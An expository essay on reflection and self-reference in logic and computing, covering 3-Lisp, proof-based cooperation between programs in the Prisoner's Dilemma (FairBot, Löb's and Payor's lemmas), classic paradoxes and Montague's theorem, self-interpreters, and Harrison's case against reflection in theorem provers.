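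An interpreter is a program that executes other programs. The 3-Lisp interpreter is a 3-Lisp program, so it needs an interpreter too, and conceptually there is an infinite tower of them. A programmer can write "reflective procedures", which run one level up as part of the interpreter. Each receives the expression the interpreter was about to process, the environment (a record of what each variable stands for) and the continuation (the computation that remains once the expression has a result).

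Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, gives the example of CATCH, an operation that lets a deeply nested computation stop early and return a result. A 3-Lisp programmer can define it in a few lines. The definition saves the continuation from the point where the program called CATCH, and an early exit resumes from there. Des Rivières also explains how a finite machine can run the infinite tower. At most levels the interpreter only processes its own standard code, so the machine can skip them and run only the levels that the program's reflective procedures affect. In the simplest scheme, the machine starts with one level and restarts with one more whenever the program needs it.

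Smith claimed that 3-Lisp unified three things that Lisp systems had offered separately: interpreters written in Lisp, names for the interpreter's basic operations, and access to the state of a run for debugging. He was also interested in programs that reason. A program for repairing circuits might guide its search with the rule "check capacitors first, because they fail more often than resistors". He wanted people to be able to state such a rule in the same language as the facts about circuits and have it change the search. He stressed this causal connection because any general-purpose computer can simulate itself, but the simulation doesn't affect what the computer does next.

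By Smith's own account, 3-Lisp only partly achieved this. A 3-Lisp program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but it cannot state that x is 3, so the language cannot express a descriptive theory of anything. A program that reflects also has access only to its state as it was a moment earlier, not to the act of reflecting. HOPL's *3-LISP*, an entry in a programming language catalogue, lists Brown and Blond among the language's descendants and records an influence on CLOS, the object system of Common Lisp. Reflection lets programmers express more without changing the language, but 3-Lisp programs cannot compute anything that ordinary programs cannot, since Smith's appendix implements 3-Lisp in an ordinary Lisp dialect.

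### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

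In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating, two players who both defect get 1 point each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

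One such equilibrium uses a program that cooperates if its opponent's text matches its own and otherwise defects. By the recursion theorem, the program can obtain its own text. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and credits J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee with describing it in the 1980s. Cooperation is fragile because the two programs defect against each other if one player adds a comment to the code or translates it into another programming language.

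A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. But when two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

### FairBot

FairBot, the program that Barasz and colleagues examine, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

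Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is not obvious, because each seems to wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. The proof also works for two FairBots with different code. Let T be Peano arithmetic, let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

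1. T ⊢ □B → A and T ⊢ □A → B, by the definition of FairBot.
2. T ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
3. T ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. T ⊢ A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

T proves A and B, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The programs' definitions make "if P is provable, then P" a theorem of T for a desirable P, so T proves P by Löb's theorem, although logicians usually read that theorem as a limit on what T can prove.

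This cooperation does not depend on matching text, so the programs still cooperate when one is translated into another programming language, and even after some changes of axioms. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, cooperates with one that uses Peano arithmetic plus ¬Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other.

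FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 points where defecting would earn 3. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating if two conditions hold: Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA), the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second check needs the extra axiom to establish, for example, that FairBot defects against a constant defector. FairBot does so because there is no proof in Peano arithmetic that the defector will cooperate, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic alone for both checks, it could not cooperate with itself.

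The definitions give these payoffs to the program named on the left:

| | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all other programs.

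### Programs with finite resources

A computer cannot run the FairBot described so far, because no program can finish an unlimited search and report that it found nothing. Critch studies FairBotₖ, which checks only proofs of at most k symbols and then stops. Here □ₖP means "P has a proof in T of at most k symbols", and p(k) is the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". The program's definition gives □ₖp(k) → p(k). Löb's theorem requires the stronger statement □p(k) → p(k), which the definition does not give, because a proof longer than k symbols would not make FairBotₖ cooperate.

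Critch therefore proved a bounded version. Let p(k) be any statement about k, and let f be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than the number of digits in k.

If T ⊢ "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then for some number K, T ⊢ "for all k > K, p(k)".

How fast f must grow depends on how much longer T's step-by-step verification of a proof is than the proof itself. Critch expects the verification's length to be roughly proportional to the proof's in practical systems, in which case f(k) = k is more than enough.

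The proof follows that of Löb's theorem while counting symbols. In place of the sentence L, it uses a formula L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g(k) is a limit smaller than f(k). A single proof of fixed length establishes L(k) for all large k. Proving L(k) for a particular k then only requires substituting that number, which adds about as many symbols as k has digits. For large k, the resulting proof fits within g(k) symbols, so T can prove that it exists, and p(k) follows.

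So FairBotₖ cooperates with itself once k is large enough. A second theorem gives the same result for two different programs with different limits, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and allows longer proofs against opponents with longer code.

### Payor's lemma

These proofs rely on Löb's theorem, whose standard proof constructs the self-referring sentence L. James Payor found a way to avoid L, which Critch presented in 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Payor's lemma is:

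If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

The proof is short:

1. T ⊢ x → (□x → x), because a true sentence follows from anything.
2. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. T ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 3 by D1.
5. T ⊢ x, from line 4 and the assumption.

The proof uses neither a diagonal sentence nor D3, the principle that what is provable is provably provable. It therefore works in every normal modal logic, a broad class of systems for reasoning about notions like necessity and belief, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out. However, the lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does. Line 3 of the proof is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so anyone who already accepts that theorem can use it to reach the conclusion from there.

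To apply the lemma, let E be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each program cooperate if T proves □E → E. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □E → E as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. By the programs' definitions, T ⊢ □(□E → E) → E, so T ⊢ E by the lemma.

This shows that the programs cooperate with one another, but not that each is safe against a defector. A program that follows this rule cooperates after proving □E → E, which seems weaker than proving E. The program is safe because, by Löb's theorem, T proves □E → E only if it proves E. *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes the related point that the equivalence between the two theorems' conditions depends on Löb's theorem.

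A different rule removes this dependence for two programs. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor has each member of a group try to prove that if its own cooperation is provable, the others will cooperate. With two programs, the rule is A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A), where A and B again mean that the first and second programs cooperate.

1. T ⊢ □A → □(□B → A), as in lines 1 and 2 of the lemma.
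2. T ⊢ □A → B, from line 1 and B's definition.
3. T ⊢ □(□A → B), from line 2 by D1.
4. T ⊢ A, from line 3 and A's definition. The same argument with the programs exchanged gives T ⊢ B.

The rule is also safe against an arbitrary opponent. Suppose the first program cooperates, so that T proves □A → B. By D1, T proves □(□A → B), and therefore proves A. By D1 again, T proves □A, and so it proves B. If T is sound, the opponent cooperates.

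### The self-reference that remains

The proof no longer uses the diagonal sentence, but the programs' definitions are still circular. A's rule mentions A's own behaviour and B's response to it, so writing the program requires the recursion theorem or something equivalent. The definition then largely takes over L's role. Payor shows this by deriving Löb's theorem from a program X that activates if T proves that its activation would make P true, so that X ↔ □(X → P). He concedes that the mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem".

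JustBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this circularity. It stores a copy of FairBot's text and cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent would cooperate with FairBot, so it does not need its own text. It does exactly as well as FairBot against opponents whose choices depend only on what is provable about other programs' behaviour. But an opponent can be written to cooperate only with programs whose text exactly matches FairBot's. JustBot cooperates with this opponent and gets 0, while FairBot gets 2. FairBot is protected because it checks how the opponent will respond to the program running the check, not merely to one that behaves like it.

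### Search costs and access to code

Proof search takes a lot of computation. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 symbols, far too many to check one by one. Good search methods might find a proof of cooperation quickly, but FairBotₖ as defined has to rule out every proof up to its limit before it can defect. Critch's theorem guarantees cooperation only above some threshold K, and its proof does not give a practical value for K.

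Predicting how some programs will play takes less computation than searching for proofs. The rules of FairBot and PrudentBot consist of □ and ordinary connectives applied to sentences about how the opponent behaves. De Jongh and Sambin's theorem removes the self-reference from such rules, so an algorithm can work out how any two of these programs will play without a proof search. A program using this method checked the results in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. But someone first has to establish that the opponent's code follows a rule of this form, and some programs, such as CliqueBot, do not.

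Another objection is that FairBot should defect at the last moment. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices simultaneously. What one prints cannot affect the other, so printing "defect" seems to gain a point. Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A program that would defect has different code, and FairBot reads that code and finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects too.

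This reply assumes that the code each program reads is the code that actually runs. A player who could show FairBot's code while running a program that always defects would get 3, and an opponent actually running FairBot would get 0. Barasz and colleagues name perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their setup, followed by the potentially intractable computations. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

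## The case that self-referential constructions are pathological

The diagonal construction that lets a program such as FairBot refer to its own behaviour also produces contradictions when applied to truth, knowledge or set membership. Some logicians and language designers conclude that a system should not allow it. They can point out that harmless and paradoxical uses often look alike, whereas a machine can check, before anyone relies on the system, that it obeys a grammatical rule forbidding self-application. On this view, avoiding the contradictions is worth losing a few useful constructions.

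### The liar, Russell's paradox and Curry's paradox

The liar paradox concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then what it states holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it states holds, so it is true. The same contradiction follows from a card with "The sentence on the other side is true" on the front and "The sentence on the other side is not true" on the back, though neither sentence refers directly to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* notes that such cycles still involve circular reference.

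Bertrand Russell found a similar contradiction about sets in 1901. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then R is a member of itself exactly if it is not. The axioms on which Gottlob Frege had based arithmetic implied that R exists, so they were inconsistent.

Curry's paradox, which Haskell Curry published in 1942, does not need the word "not". Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then 0 = 1".

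1. Suppose that C is true. Then if C is true, 0 = 1.
2. Since we are supposing that C is true, 0 = 1.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if C is true, then 0 = 1. This is C itself, so C is true.
4. From step 3, 0 = 1.

Curry's argument works equally well with any other sentence in place of 0 = 1. Some philosophers accept that the liar sentence is both true and untrue, and change the logic so that one contradiction no longer implies everything. Priest, who defends this response, points out in Inference that nobody can accept Curry's argument in the same way, because it proves every sentence directly.

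### Types and levels of language

In 1908, Russell published a solution that made the troublesome expressions ungrammatical. In the simplified form that later logicians adopted, individuals have type 0, sets of individuals have type 1, sets of those sets have type 2, and so on. The expression "x is a member of y" is grammatical only if y is exactly one type above x. "R is a member of R" is then meaningless, and nobody can define R.

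The same idea works for functions. A function that takes inputs of type A and returns outputs of type B has the type A → B. For the function to accept itself as an input, A and A → B would have to be the same type, which is impossible because A → B is always a longer expression than A. The proof assistant HOL uses a logic of this kind.

Tarski's solution is to separate a language from the language that describes it. A language L₀ has no predicate for its own truth. A richer language L₁ has the predicate "true₀" for sentences of L₀, L₂ has "true₁" for sentences of L₁, and so on. The sentence "This sentence is not true₀" belongs to L₁, not L₀, so it cannot be true₀. It is therefore correct, and L₂ can describe it as true₁ without contradiction, because "true₀" and "true₁" are different predicates.

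Neither cure removes self-reference altogether. Gödel's 1931 paper was about a system with Russell's types, and the diagonal lemma holds in that system. The types rule out sets that are members of themselves and functions that take themselves as inputs, but not sentences that refer to themselves through a code.

Levels of language also exclude a good deal of ordinary talk, as Saul Kripke argued in "Outline of a Theory of Truth" (1975). Suppose Jones says, "Most of what Nixon said about Watergate is false", and Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". Each sentence would have to belong to a higher level than the other. Yet if nearly all of Nixon's other statements about Watergate were false, Jones is right, and so is Nixon here, provided Jones said nothing else about Watergate. A contradiction can arise only if the true and false statements among Nixon's others are equal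 in number or differ by one. Because that depends on what the two men said and not on grammar, a grammatical rule strict enough to exclude every paradox must also exclude harmless sentences.

### Yablo's paradox and Kripke's theory of truth

A ban on self-reference may also exclude too little. In 1985 Stephen Yablo described an infinite list of sentences, each of which reads "Every later sentence in this list is untrue". No sentence in the list refers to itself or to any earlier sentence, but the list still leads to a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* quotes his argument. If sentence 5 is true, then every later sentence is untrue, including sentence 6. But then everything after sentence 6 is untrue, which makes sentence 6 true. So sentence 5 cannot be true. That means some later sentence is true, and the same argument applies to that one.

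Philosophers dispute whether Yablo's paradox avoids circularity. Priest argued in 1997 that it does not. Nobody can write down infinitely many sentences, so we have to specify them all at once with a general formula, roughly "for every number y greater than x, this formula is untrue of y", and that formula refers to itself. Yablo's defenders reply that a circular description of the list does not make the sentences in it circular.

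Separating languages does not by itself prevent paradox. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Tarski's hierarchy must also have a lowest level. If the levels descend forever, each sentence in a list like Yablo's can belong to a language above those of all the later sentences, and the paradox returns even though no language describes itself.

Kripke's own theory keeps a single language with its own truth predicate, and it lets some sentences be neither true nor false. It assigns truth values in stages:

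1. Begin with sentences that can be settled without the word "true", such as "Snow is white".
2. Use the results to settle sentences about those sentences, such as "'Snow is white' is true".
3. Repeat, through infinitely many stages if necessary, until a further stage would settle nothing new.

Later stages add truth values but never change one, so the process eventually reaches a stage that adds nothing. From then on, P and "P is true" always have the same status. Jones's and Nixon's sentences get truth values whenever the other facts settle them. The liar sentence never gets one, because it could get one only if it already had one. Yablo's sentences never get truth values either, because the value of each depends on the values of infinitely many others.

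In Kripke's theory the liar is not true, but the sentence "The liar is not true" is equivalent to the liar, so it has no truth value in the language. Kripke conceded that saying the liar is not true requires a further language, so he did not escape Tarski's hierarchy completely.

### Montague's theorem

Richard Montague showed in 1963 that notions weaker than truth lead to the same trouble. Let N be a predicate that applies to codes of sentences, and read N(P) as "P is known" or "P is necessary". Suppose that T contains arithmetic and that two principles hold for every sentence P in its language:

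- **Schema:** T ⊢ N(P) → P. Whatever is known is true.
- **Rule:** if T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ N(P). Whatever T proves is known.

These look like the least that anyone could ask of knowledge in an ideal reasoner. But the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G equivalent to "G is not known":

1. T ⊢ G ↔ ¬N(G), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ N(G) → G, by the schema.
3. T ⊢ N(G) → ¬N(G), from lines 1 and 2.
4. T ⊢ ¬N(G), from line 3, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false.
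5. T ⊢ G, from lines 1 and 4.
6. T ⊢ N(G), from line 5 by the rule.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so T is inconsistent.

The provability predicate □ avoids the inconsistency because it satisfies the rule but, by Löb's theorem, not the schema. Conversely, adding the reflection schema to T gives a theory that satisfies the schema for □, where □ still means provability in T. This larger theory does not satisfy the rule, because it proves both Con(T) and that T does not prove Con(T).

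Dropping the requirement that everything known is true does not help much. In 1980 Richmond Thomason proved a similar theorem about belief, and Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* lists its axioms. The agent believes the theorems of arithmetic and the logical consequences of its beliefs. For every sentence, it believes that if it believes the sentence, the sentence is true. Whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it, and it never believes a contradiction. Montague's argument then applies within the agent's beliefs, so the agent comes to believe both that it does not believe G and that it does.

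One way to avoid the problem is to treat "the agent knows that" like "not", as an operator that attaches to a sentence rather than a predicate that applies to the sentence's code. The diagonal lemma then can't be used to construct a sentence that refers to whether it is itself known. But the agent can no longer generalise about what someone knows. It can't express Bolander's example, the belief that agent 1 knows everything agent 2 knows. Nor can it express an example Perlis gives in *Languages with Self Reference II*, the belief that one of its own beliefs is false, which any fallible reasoner ought to be able to express.

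Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque found a less drastic restriction in 1986. They kept N as a predicate but applied Montague's principles only to "regular" sentences, in which N always applies to the code of a particular regular formula and never to a variable. "There is a number x such that the agent knows that Mike's telephone number is x" is regular, and so is "Agent 1 believes that agent 2 is right about when the trains leave". G is not regular, because it applies N to a number specified by a computation. With this restriction the principles are consistent.

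Bolander's proof shows why. We can draw an arrow from each sentence to the simpler sentences that determine its truth value, for example from "not P" to P and from N(P) to P. Every chain of arrows that starts from a regular sentence ends, so the truth values can be worked out from the bottom up, much as in Kripke's construction. But the arrows from G lead back to G, so following them never reaches an end.

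The regular sentences still exclude the generalisations that made the predicate attractive, such as "The user believes that the system only utters what it believes". Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus recovered many of these generalisations in 1998 by letting a quantifier range only over a designated class of sentences. In Bolander's version of their proof, that class is the regular sentences, so the user's belief covers the system's regular utterances but not an utterance such as G.

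### Languages in which every program halts

Smith's 3-Lisp, like many ordinary programming languages, has an interpreter written in itself. A language in which every program halts apparently cannot have one. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) sets out the standard argument. Suppose that each program takes numbers to numbers and has a number as its code. Suppose also that the language contains an interpreter u, so that u(p, x) is the result of running the program with code p on input x.

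1. Write the program d(x) = u(x, x) + 1.
2. The program d belongs to the language, because u does. Call its code k.
3. By the definition of d, d(k) = u(k, k) + 1.
4. Since u is an interpreter, u(k, k) = d(k).
5. So d(k) = d(k) + 1, which no number satisfies.

In an ordinary language the computation of d(k) never ends, so there is no contradiction. A designer must therefore give up either the interpreter or the guarantee that every program halts. The guarantee matters in proof assistants that treat proofs as programs, because a program that ran forever could pass as a proof of any statement.

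This argument does not cover every language with such a guarantee, although researchers believed for years that it did. Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, built a self-interpreter for System Fω, a typed language in which every program halts. The argument fails for Fω at the step u(x, x), which uses x both as the code of a program and as that program's input. This works if all codes are numbers. In Fω, the type of a code reflects the type of the program it encodes, so the type checker may not accept x in both roles. Érdi (2015), in a talk also called *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, stresses that applying d to its code may be ill-typed even if d and its code are each well-typed.

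The codes have to be inert data, with no computation left to carry out, and different programs need different codes. Brown and Palsberg's simpler construction achieves this with a marker, m:

1. Wherever the program applies a function f to an input a, write m(f)(a) instead. Nothing can run, because m is unknown.
2. Turn the whole expression into a function of m. This function is the program's code.
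3. To run the program, supply the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Each m(f)(a) becomes f(a), and the computation proceeds.

They also developed a richer coding that lets programs in Fω measure the size of a coded program or transform it.

How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) shows that practically any language of this kind with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter by Brown and Palsberg's definition. For example, a program's code could be a pair of an identifying number and the program's finished result, and the "interpreter" could just return the result. Bauer regards his construction as an abuse of the definition because it lacks the good structure of Brown and Palsberg's, and he asked for a better one.

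Ding and Zhang use a stricter definition, closer to practice, in which an interpreter accepts the text of any program, reports type errors itself, and returns the code of the result. All codes then have the same type. If the codes of a program and its input can also be combined, a version of d is again well-typed and leads to the same contradiction. *Typed Self Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (2017), also by Brown and Palsberg, presents an interpreter that returns the code of the result and still has typed codes. But its language has recursive types, which in general allow programs that never halt. So the old argument still rules out ordinary interpreters, which work on plain text.

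### Wand's theorem about equivalent programs

A compiler can replace 2 + 3 with 5 if no program behaves differently as a result. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the observable result of any complete program. Optimisation and proofs of correctness both rely on many such pairs existing.

Mitchell Wand showed in "The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial" (1998) that unrestricted access to the meta level destroys nearly all equivalences between expressions. A fexpr is a procedure that receives its operands as unevaluated expressions, as 3-Lisp's reflective procedures do. Wand added fexprs to the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. Two expressions are then equivalent only if they are identical up to the renaming of bound variables, because some fexpr gives different results for any two that differ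 in other ways. For instance, a fexpr that counts the symbols in its operand returns 3 for 2 + 3 but 1 for 5.

Lisp's ordinary quotation, which also turns expressions into data, seems safer than fexprs. In a newsgroup post, *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, DAY (2012) quotes Albert Meyer's observation that quotation takes effect when the system reads a program, not while the program runs, and that a program cannot pass the quotation operator to a procedure. A compiler can therefore find the quoted expressions in advance and leave them unchanged. With fexprs, it may be unable to determine before the program runs whether a procedure will evaluate an operand or inspect it.

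John Shutt (2013), in *Explicit evaluation*, argues that the result also depends on how one models evaluation. Wand's model runs an expression unless something marks it as data, whereas Shutt's treats every expression as data until an explicit instruction evaluates it. Surrounding code can't stop that instruction or look inside it, so "evaluate 2 + 3" and "evaluate 5" are interchangeable everywhere. Shutt's calculus has many such equivalences, and it becomes an ordinary lambda calculus if one removes symbols and lists. But he concedes that Wand's conclusion still holds for the source expressions themselves, so a compiler can simplify an expression only if it knows the expression will be evaluated. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes instead to let a program modify its interpreter only if it supplies a proof that the change is acceptable.

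### The Paris–Harrington theorem

A different objection is that self-reference produces only curiosities. Gödel's sentence G is interesting only because of how he constructed it, and mathematicians had worked for centuries without meeting anything like it. If all unprovable sentences were of this kind, the theorems that reflection adds would hardly matter.

Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington gave the best-known reply in 1977. They started from a theorem of Frank Ramsey, which states that for any numbers n, k and m, there is an M large enough to guarantee the following. If each n-element subset of {1, 2, …, M} is given one of k colours, then some set H of at least m of these numbers has n-element subsets that are all the same colour. Paris and Harrington added the condition that H must have at least as many members as its smallest number. For example, {3, 7, 12} meets this condition, but {4, 7,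 12} would need a fourth member.

The strengthened statement is still true and follows quickly from a version of Ramsey's theorem for infinite sets. But Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove it. Paris and Harrington showed that the statement is equivalent, within Peano arithmetic, to the 1-consistency of Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proved the statement, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

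This refutes the claim that only coded statements about proofs are unprovable. It is weaker evidence that ordinary mathematicians run into unprovable statements, because Paris and Harrington were looking for one and chose their condition to get it. Goodstein's theorem is a better example, because Reuben Goodstein published it in 1944, and Paris and Laurence Kirby proved only in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

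### Which combinations cause the trouble

The diagonal lemma holds in arithmetic, which is consistent as far as anyone knows, so self-reference alone does not produce a contradiction. The contradiction in Montague's theorem also requires a predicate that satisfies both the schema and the rule for every sentence, including sentences that the diagonal lemma constructs with that predicate. The contradiction in the argument about interpreters requires a guarantee that every program halts and an interpreter that can run any program on any program's code. Wand's theorem shows that if a running program can inspect any expression, a compiler can't treat expressions as interchangeable merely because they have the same value, but this is not a contradiction.

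Each combination leaves a choice about what to give up, which can even be a rule of logic. Priest describes theories of arithmetic that prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □P → P. They also prove some contradictions, but not every sentence, because in these theories Q does not always follow from P and "if P then Q". Few mathematicians would want to reason without that rule.

The case for excluding self-reference is therefore strongest when a designer wants an unrestricted truth or knowledge predicate, or a guarantee that programs halt. It is much weaker against the constructions in the previous two sections. Turing's and Feferman's progressions and FairBot all use provability predicates, which satisfy the rule but not the schema, so Montague's argument does not apply to them.

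## The case that theorem provers can do without reflection

The designers of a theorem prover cannot foresee every kind of reasoning its users will need, so users must be able to extend it. Someone who wants a faster way to simplify equations could add it as a new rule, but a mistake in the rule might let the prover accept false statements. In his 1995 survey, Harrison compared two safer methods. In one, the new procedure must produce an ordinary proof each time it runs. In the other, reflection, someone uses the prover to show once that the procedure is correct, and from then on the prover accepts its answers. Harrison concluded that nobody had shown a practical need for reflection.

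### Theorems built from primitive rules

Robin Milner and his assistants in Edinburgh developed the first method in the mid-1970s for a prover called LCF. ML, the programming language they created for it, lets a designer define a data type for theorems. Only a few functions can create a value of this type, and each carries out one primitive rule of the logic, such as inferring Q from P and P → Q. HOL, which follows the same design, had eight such rules when Harrison wrote. Users can write programs that combine these functions in any way, but ML rejects any program that would create a theorem without them. A faulty program may therefore fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the primitive rules and ML work correctly.

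A procedure can search for a proof by any means, because only the proof it finds has to go through the primitive rules. It might examine millions of formulas before it reaches a contradiction, but the derivation of that contradiction is usually short. Similarly, factorising a polynomial is hard, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Isabelle, another prover in the LCF tradition, works this way when it calls on outside solvers. Schurr, Fleury and Desharnais describe a command that reconstructs proofs found by the solver veriT in Isabelle.

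### Verifying a shortcut

Reflection uses the provability predicate □. Suppose a program tests formulas, and let D(x) be a formula of T meaning that the program accepts the formula with code x.

1. Prove once, in T, that D(⌜φ⌝) → □φ for every formula φ.
2. To prove a particular φ, run the program on it. If the program accepts φ, then T ⊢ D(⌜φ⌝), because T can verify any finite calculation.
3. From lines 1 and 2, T ⊢ □φ.
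4. By the reflection rule, T ⊢ φ.

This saves the prover from constructing an ordinary proof of φ. It saves the most work if the prover runs the program directly and accepts its answer, instead of deriving D(⌜φ⌝) step by step.

Stanisław Leśniewski provided a striking example of such a shortcut in 1929. It concerns formulas built from variables with a single connective, ≡, which means "if and only if". The axioms are all formulas of the following forms, where p, q and r can be any formulas:

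- p ≡ p
- (p ≡ q) ≡ (q ≡ p)
- (p ≡ (q ≡ r)) ≡ ((p ≡ q) ≡ r)

The only rule is to infer q from p ≡ q and p. Leśniewski showed that a formula is provable exactly when each variable occurs in it an even number of times. Provable formulas have this property because p, q and r each occur twice in every axiom that mentions them, and the rule preserves it. If a variable occurs an even number of times in both p ≡ q and p, it also does in q. Conversely, the second and third axioms let us reorder and regroup a formula with this property until equal variables stand side by side, and each such pair is an instance of the first axiom.

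The formula ((p ≡ q) ≡ r) ≡ (r ≡ (q ≡ p)) is provable because each variable occurs an even number of times, while p ≡ (p ≡ p) is not, because p occurs three times. A program can settle a formula with thousands of variables by counting these occurrences, whereas a proof from the axioms has to rearrange the variables one step at a time.

### The advocates' case

Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz argued in 1979 that users of LCF can only combine existing rules, not add really new ones. They expected reflection to make important theorems much easier to prove. One of their examples was an "algebra" rule that would prove any algebraic identity in one step. They also pointed out that new rules can drastically shorten proofs in systems that do not allow lemmas.

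Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, described in 1980, was perhaps the first reasoning system to use reflection. It included a theory called META about FOL's own formulas and proofs, and a rule for moving between φ and the statement in META that φ is provable. Users could also attach programs to symbols, so that FOL computed a sum by running an addition program. FOL did not check these programs, so a user could attach one to "+" that turned 1 + 1 into 1, and FOL would accept false equations.

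Robert Boyer and J Moore took more care over soundness when they added reflection to their prover NQTHM in 1981. Users could install their own procedures for simplifying expressions, which Boyer and Moore called metafunctions. NQTHM first had to prove that the metafunction turns every expression into one with the same value, for all values of the variables. It then compiled the metafunction and ran it directly. Their example was a metafunction that cancels equal terms on both sides of an equation, which one of them proved correct in a day.

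### Harrison's answers

Davis and Schwartz counted steps without considering how much work each step takes. Their algebra rule would have to check, for example, that a₁ + … + aₙ and b₁ + … + bₙ contain the same terms in a different order. Even with sorting, this takes about n log n comparisons. A careful procedure in HOL can prove the same equation from the associative and commutative laws in about n log n steps, so the verified rule would gain at most a constant factor. Harrison also dismissed the point about systems without lemmas, because nobody would base a general theorem prover on one.

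Some advocates of reflection claimed that ordinary mathematics is full of theorems about proofs, which a prover cannot state unless it can describe its own logic. Sean Matthews gave the example that (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ in a commutative group. The usual first-order axioms for groups provide no way to express the nth power for a variable n. HOL's logic is higher-order, so its users can define powers and prove the statement by induction as an ordinary theorem. They can also prove a single theorem about all polynomials, represented as lists of coefficients, and then apply it to any particular polynomial in a few steps.

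Harrison tested the speed of LCF on binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that show how the truth of a formula depends on its variables. Engineers use them to check circuits. They are a difficult case for LCF because fast programs for them rely on shared data structures, and there is no quick way to check the answer afterwards. Harrison's version, which carried out every step by primitive inference, ran about 40 times slower than a direct ML program. He argued that a constant-factor slowdown like this seldom makes a computation infeasible, and that most HOL users spent far more time thinking of proofs than waiting for HOL to run them.

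With reflection, the correctness theorem is about a function defined in the prover's logic, but the computer runs a compiled program, which may behave differently. NQTHM's version of Lisp silently gave wrong results for integers beyond a certain size, so Boyer and Moore wrote an addition function that failed in those cases instead. They had no proof that the compiled programs matched the verified functions. Harrison's *Metatheory and reflection* (1996) adds that, according to Boyer, NQTHM's users did not use metafunctions much.

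### His exceptions, and proofs too long to write

Harrison conceded that arithmetic was different, because a processor can add two numbers in one instruction, whereas HOL had to derive the sum from the rules of logic, which could be enormously slower. He also expected trouble with fast algorithms for checking hardware and with a method that proves geometrical theorems by manipulating polynomials of very high degree. He did not claim that his conclusions applied to provers other than HOL.

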